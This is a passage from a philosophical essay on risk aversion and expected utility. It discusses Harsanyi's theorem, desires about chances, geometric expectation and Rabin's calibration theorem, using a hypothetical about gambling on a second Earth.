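It follows that overall good is a sum of individual utilities. Suppose that for each of two patients, ten more years of life for certain are as good as a 71% chance of twenty. If the patients count equally, giving each ten years has a total utility of 1.42, while giving one twenty years and the other none has a total of 1. Utility therefore determines how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, as well as possible gains and losses for one person. Broome thinks this makes it much more plausible that utility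 measures wellbeing. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) extends the reasoning to different times within a life.

*Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?*, a forum post about alternatives to expected utility, describes a choice in which only 1,000 people remain. One option gives a 51% chance that all of them survive and a 49% chance that none do, and the other saves 500 people chosen at random. Each person has a 51% chance of survival under the first option and a 50% chance under the second. Since each person either lives or dies, the first is better for everyone, whatever their attitudes to risk. If Bob maximises the expected square root of the number of survivors, he chooses the second. He must then either reject Harsanyi's third premise or value something besides what is good for each person, such as the survival of humanity. If he does value something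 else, he and Alice may disagree about values after all.

This argument doesn't apply directly to Cowen's offer, because the theorem assumes a fixed population. If Bob refuses, the people of the second Earth never exist, so we can't say his refusal is worse for them in the same way.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark had a more general objection. Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, but the theorem adds up utilities without showing that they are amounts of wellbeing. Harsanyi replied that it would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation" to choose policies by adding up these numbers while refusing to call them measures of welfare.

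In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is about words. Calling one cubic package "twice as big" as another could refer to its width, the area of its faces or its volume. The bigger package is the same on all three measures, but how much bigger it is depends on the measure. Greaves suggests that "how much better" was similarly indefinite before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to define it in terms of utility. On this view, there may be no fact about whether Bob differs from Alice over values or over risk.

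That seems less convincing for Alice and Bob than for wellbeing in general, because they explained what they meant by "twice as good". The second Earth would have as many people as the first, with equally good lives, and the value of each life wouldn't depend on how many others there were. We could still use "goodness" to mean Bob's utility, but then saying that the second Earth adds less good would no longer imply that its people matter less to him.

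### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley think Bob can value Earths as Alice does, but they deny that his attitude to risk is separate from his desires. Buchak describes the risk function as neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that desires are attitudes we try to make the world fit, and that risk-averse people try to make the world less risky, for instance by hedging their bets.

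Their theory extends Richard Jeffrey's decision theory so that people can have desires about chances as well as outcomes. Bob might value two Earths twice as much as one, but value a chance *p* of getting them at only *p*² times their value. A 51% chance of two Earths is then worth 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 Earths to him, so he refuses the gamble. He would be indifferent at about 71%. This resembles Buchak's theory with the risk function *p*², except that the function can differ from one good to another. For example, a professional gambler might be risk-neutral about money but very cautious about his health.

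Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms rule out such desires, because they make the value of a gamble equal to the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Stefánsson and Bradley show that this condition amounts to not caring what chance an outcome had once we know it happened. They argue that rationality doesn't require this, because it restricts what people may value rather than how their values fit together.

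If they are right, the common reply is correct that Alice and Bob disagree about values but wrong about which ones, because Alice and Bob agree on how bad extinction is and disagree only on how bad it is to risk it. The utility function that represents Bob's preferences also has to include the odds, as Pettigrew's redescription did, so it fails the third test.

The theory treats objective chances differently from a person's uncertainty about facts that are already settled, which has a surprising consequence for Bob. Suppose the way a machine was built determines whether it will create a second Earth or destroy the first, and Bob is 51% confident that it will create one. His dislike of intermediate chances doesn't apply, because the objective chance of success is already either 0 or 1. He averages the two possibilities in the ordinary way, gets 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and switches the machine on,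 because leaving it off has a value of only 1.

In experiments, most people have the opposite preference and would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one that has either two heads or two tails. Stefánsson and Bradley can explain this preference together with risk aversion if a person values each further unit of a good less than the one before. That explanation doesn't work for Bob, because he values every Earth equally. Many extinction risks also resemble the machine, since an asteroid, for example, is either already on course to hit us or not. A desire about chances would give Bob no reason for extra caution about such a risk.

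### Averaging utilities by multiplication

*Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* suggests that Bob could agree with Alice about every utility and average them differently. Instead of adding, he multiplies:

G = *u*(x₁)^p₁ × *u*(x₂)^p₂ × …

With one unit of utility per Earth, Cowen's offer scores 2^0.51 × 0^0.49 = 0, while refusing scores 1. This version of Bob would refuse unless he were certain to win. If losing the gamble left 1% of the Earth's value intact, he would accept at an 87% chance of winning.

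The logarithm of this geometric expectation is the expected logarithm of utility, so the two rank gambles identically. The post acknowledges this but calls it odd to say that Bob maximises logarithmic utility, since he and Alice had already agreed on their utilities. That objection assumes that goodness has a scale independent of gambles. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, the logarithm is Bob's true measure of goodness, and he was wrong to think that he agreed with Alice.

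Whether Bob maximises expected utility therefore depends on which scale we call utility, but the choice of scale doesn't affect whether he obeys the axioms, which concern only his preferences among gambles. If every outcome has a value above zero, he obeys all four. If extinction has a value of zero, he violates continuity by refusing any gamble that risks it, however small the chance. He also violates independence, because mixing the same chance of extinction into any two gambles reduces both scores to zero. The post's remedy is to minimise the chance of a zero outcome and use the geometric expectation only to break ties, which gives avoiding ruin lexical priority.

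As with a ceiling on utility, Bob's decision would depend on how many other Earths there are, and with 100 others he would accept Cowen's offer. A commenter on the post adds that the rule doesn't work when some outcomes have negative utility, so Bob couldn't use it to compare extinction with a future full of suffering.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

If people's cautious choices showed what they value, we would have to attribute absurd values to people who make some very common choices. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin 2000) considers someone who refuses, at every level of wealth, to toss a fair coin that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails. If she maximises expected utility and her utility is a concave function of final wealth, she must also refuse a toss that costs $1,000 on tails, however much it pays on heads.

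A rough version of the argument shows why:

1. She refuses the coin, so gaining $110 adds no more utility than losing $100 takes away. The average dollar she might gain is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the average dollar she might lose.
2. Because her utility is concave, a dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much when she is $110 richer as when she is $100 poorer. She refuses at every level of wealth, so a dollar loses at least 1/11 of its value with each further $210.
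3. All possible gains together are then worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 times as much as a dollar is worth to her today.
4. In the other direction, a dollar becomes at least a tenth more valuable with each $210 she loses. Losing $1,680 therefore costs her at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,402 times today's value of a dollar.

She would therefore refuse to risk $1,680 on a fair coin, whatever the prize, and Rabin's more exact proof lowers the figure to $1,000. Similarly extreme refusals follow even if she turns down the small bets only at some levels of wealth. If she refuses a fair coin flip to lose $100 or gain $125 whenever she has less than $100,000, then at $90,000 she must refuse one to lose $600 or gain $36 billion.

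Samuelson's colleague refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. According to Rabin, a utility function that explained this refusal would make a dollar worth 800 billion billion times as much to him if he were $10,000 poorer. An economist who took that function to express his values would conclude that he considered a $10,000 loss an almost unimaginable catastrophe.

The utility functions that protect the saver from ruin don't lead to these refusals. With $100,000, she accepts Rabin's coin even under the exponential function that limits her lifetime chance of ruin to 1%, and someone with logarithmic utility accepts it once they have $1,100. So a person who refuses the coin is probably not expressing a fear of ruin.

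The theorem counts equally against both interpretations of utility, because the proof uses only the shape of the function. Someone who says she values every dollar equally and that her utility function is concave only because she dislikes risk must still turn down the $36 billion.

Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, replies that the axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of final wealth. They could be gains and losses, in which case a person can refuse the small coin bet at every level of wealth and still accept excellent large bets. Rubinstein admits that this allows inconsistency over time. Someone with nothing might prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000 but, once given the $1,000, refuse a fair coin flip to lose $10 or win $11. Her preferences don't determine what she will do if she is given the money and then offered the bet.

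Rabin also thinks that people respond to gains and losses, and give losses more weight. Experiments support this. In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues attribute the refusals to people judging outcomes against a reference point, and find no contribution from the curvature of utility. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) defends expected utility over final wealth by showing that the extreme predictions don't follow without the assumption that the probabilities are objective. It also cites Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal's finding that the problem persists in many theories that reject expected utility.

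Rubinstein's reply is less helpful for ruin, because ruin is a level of wealth rather than a size of loss. Losing $100,000 would ruin the saver but not a millionaire, so a function of gains and losses would have to change with the saver's wealth to represent her fear of ruin. To find out how bad she thinks ruin is, we would have to ask her about bets that could ruin her. Even then, her answers might reflect her attitude to risk as well as her values.
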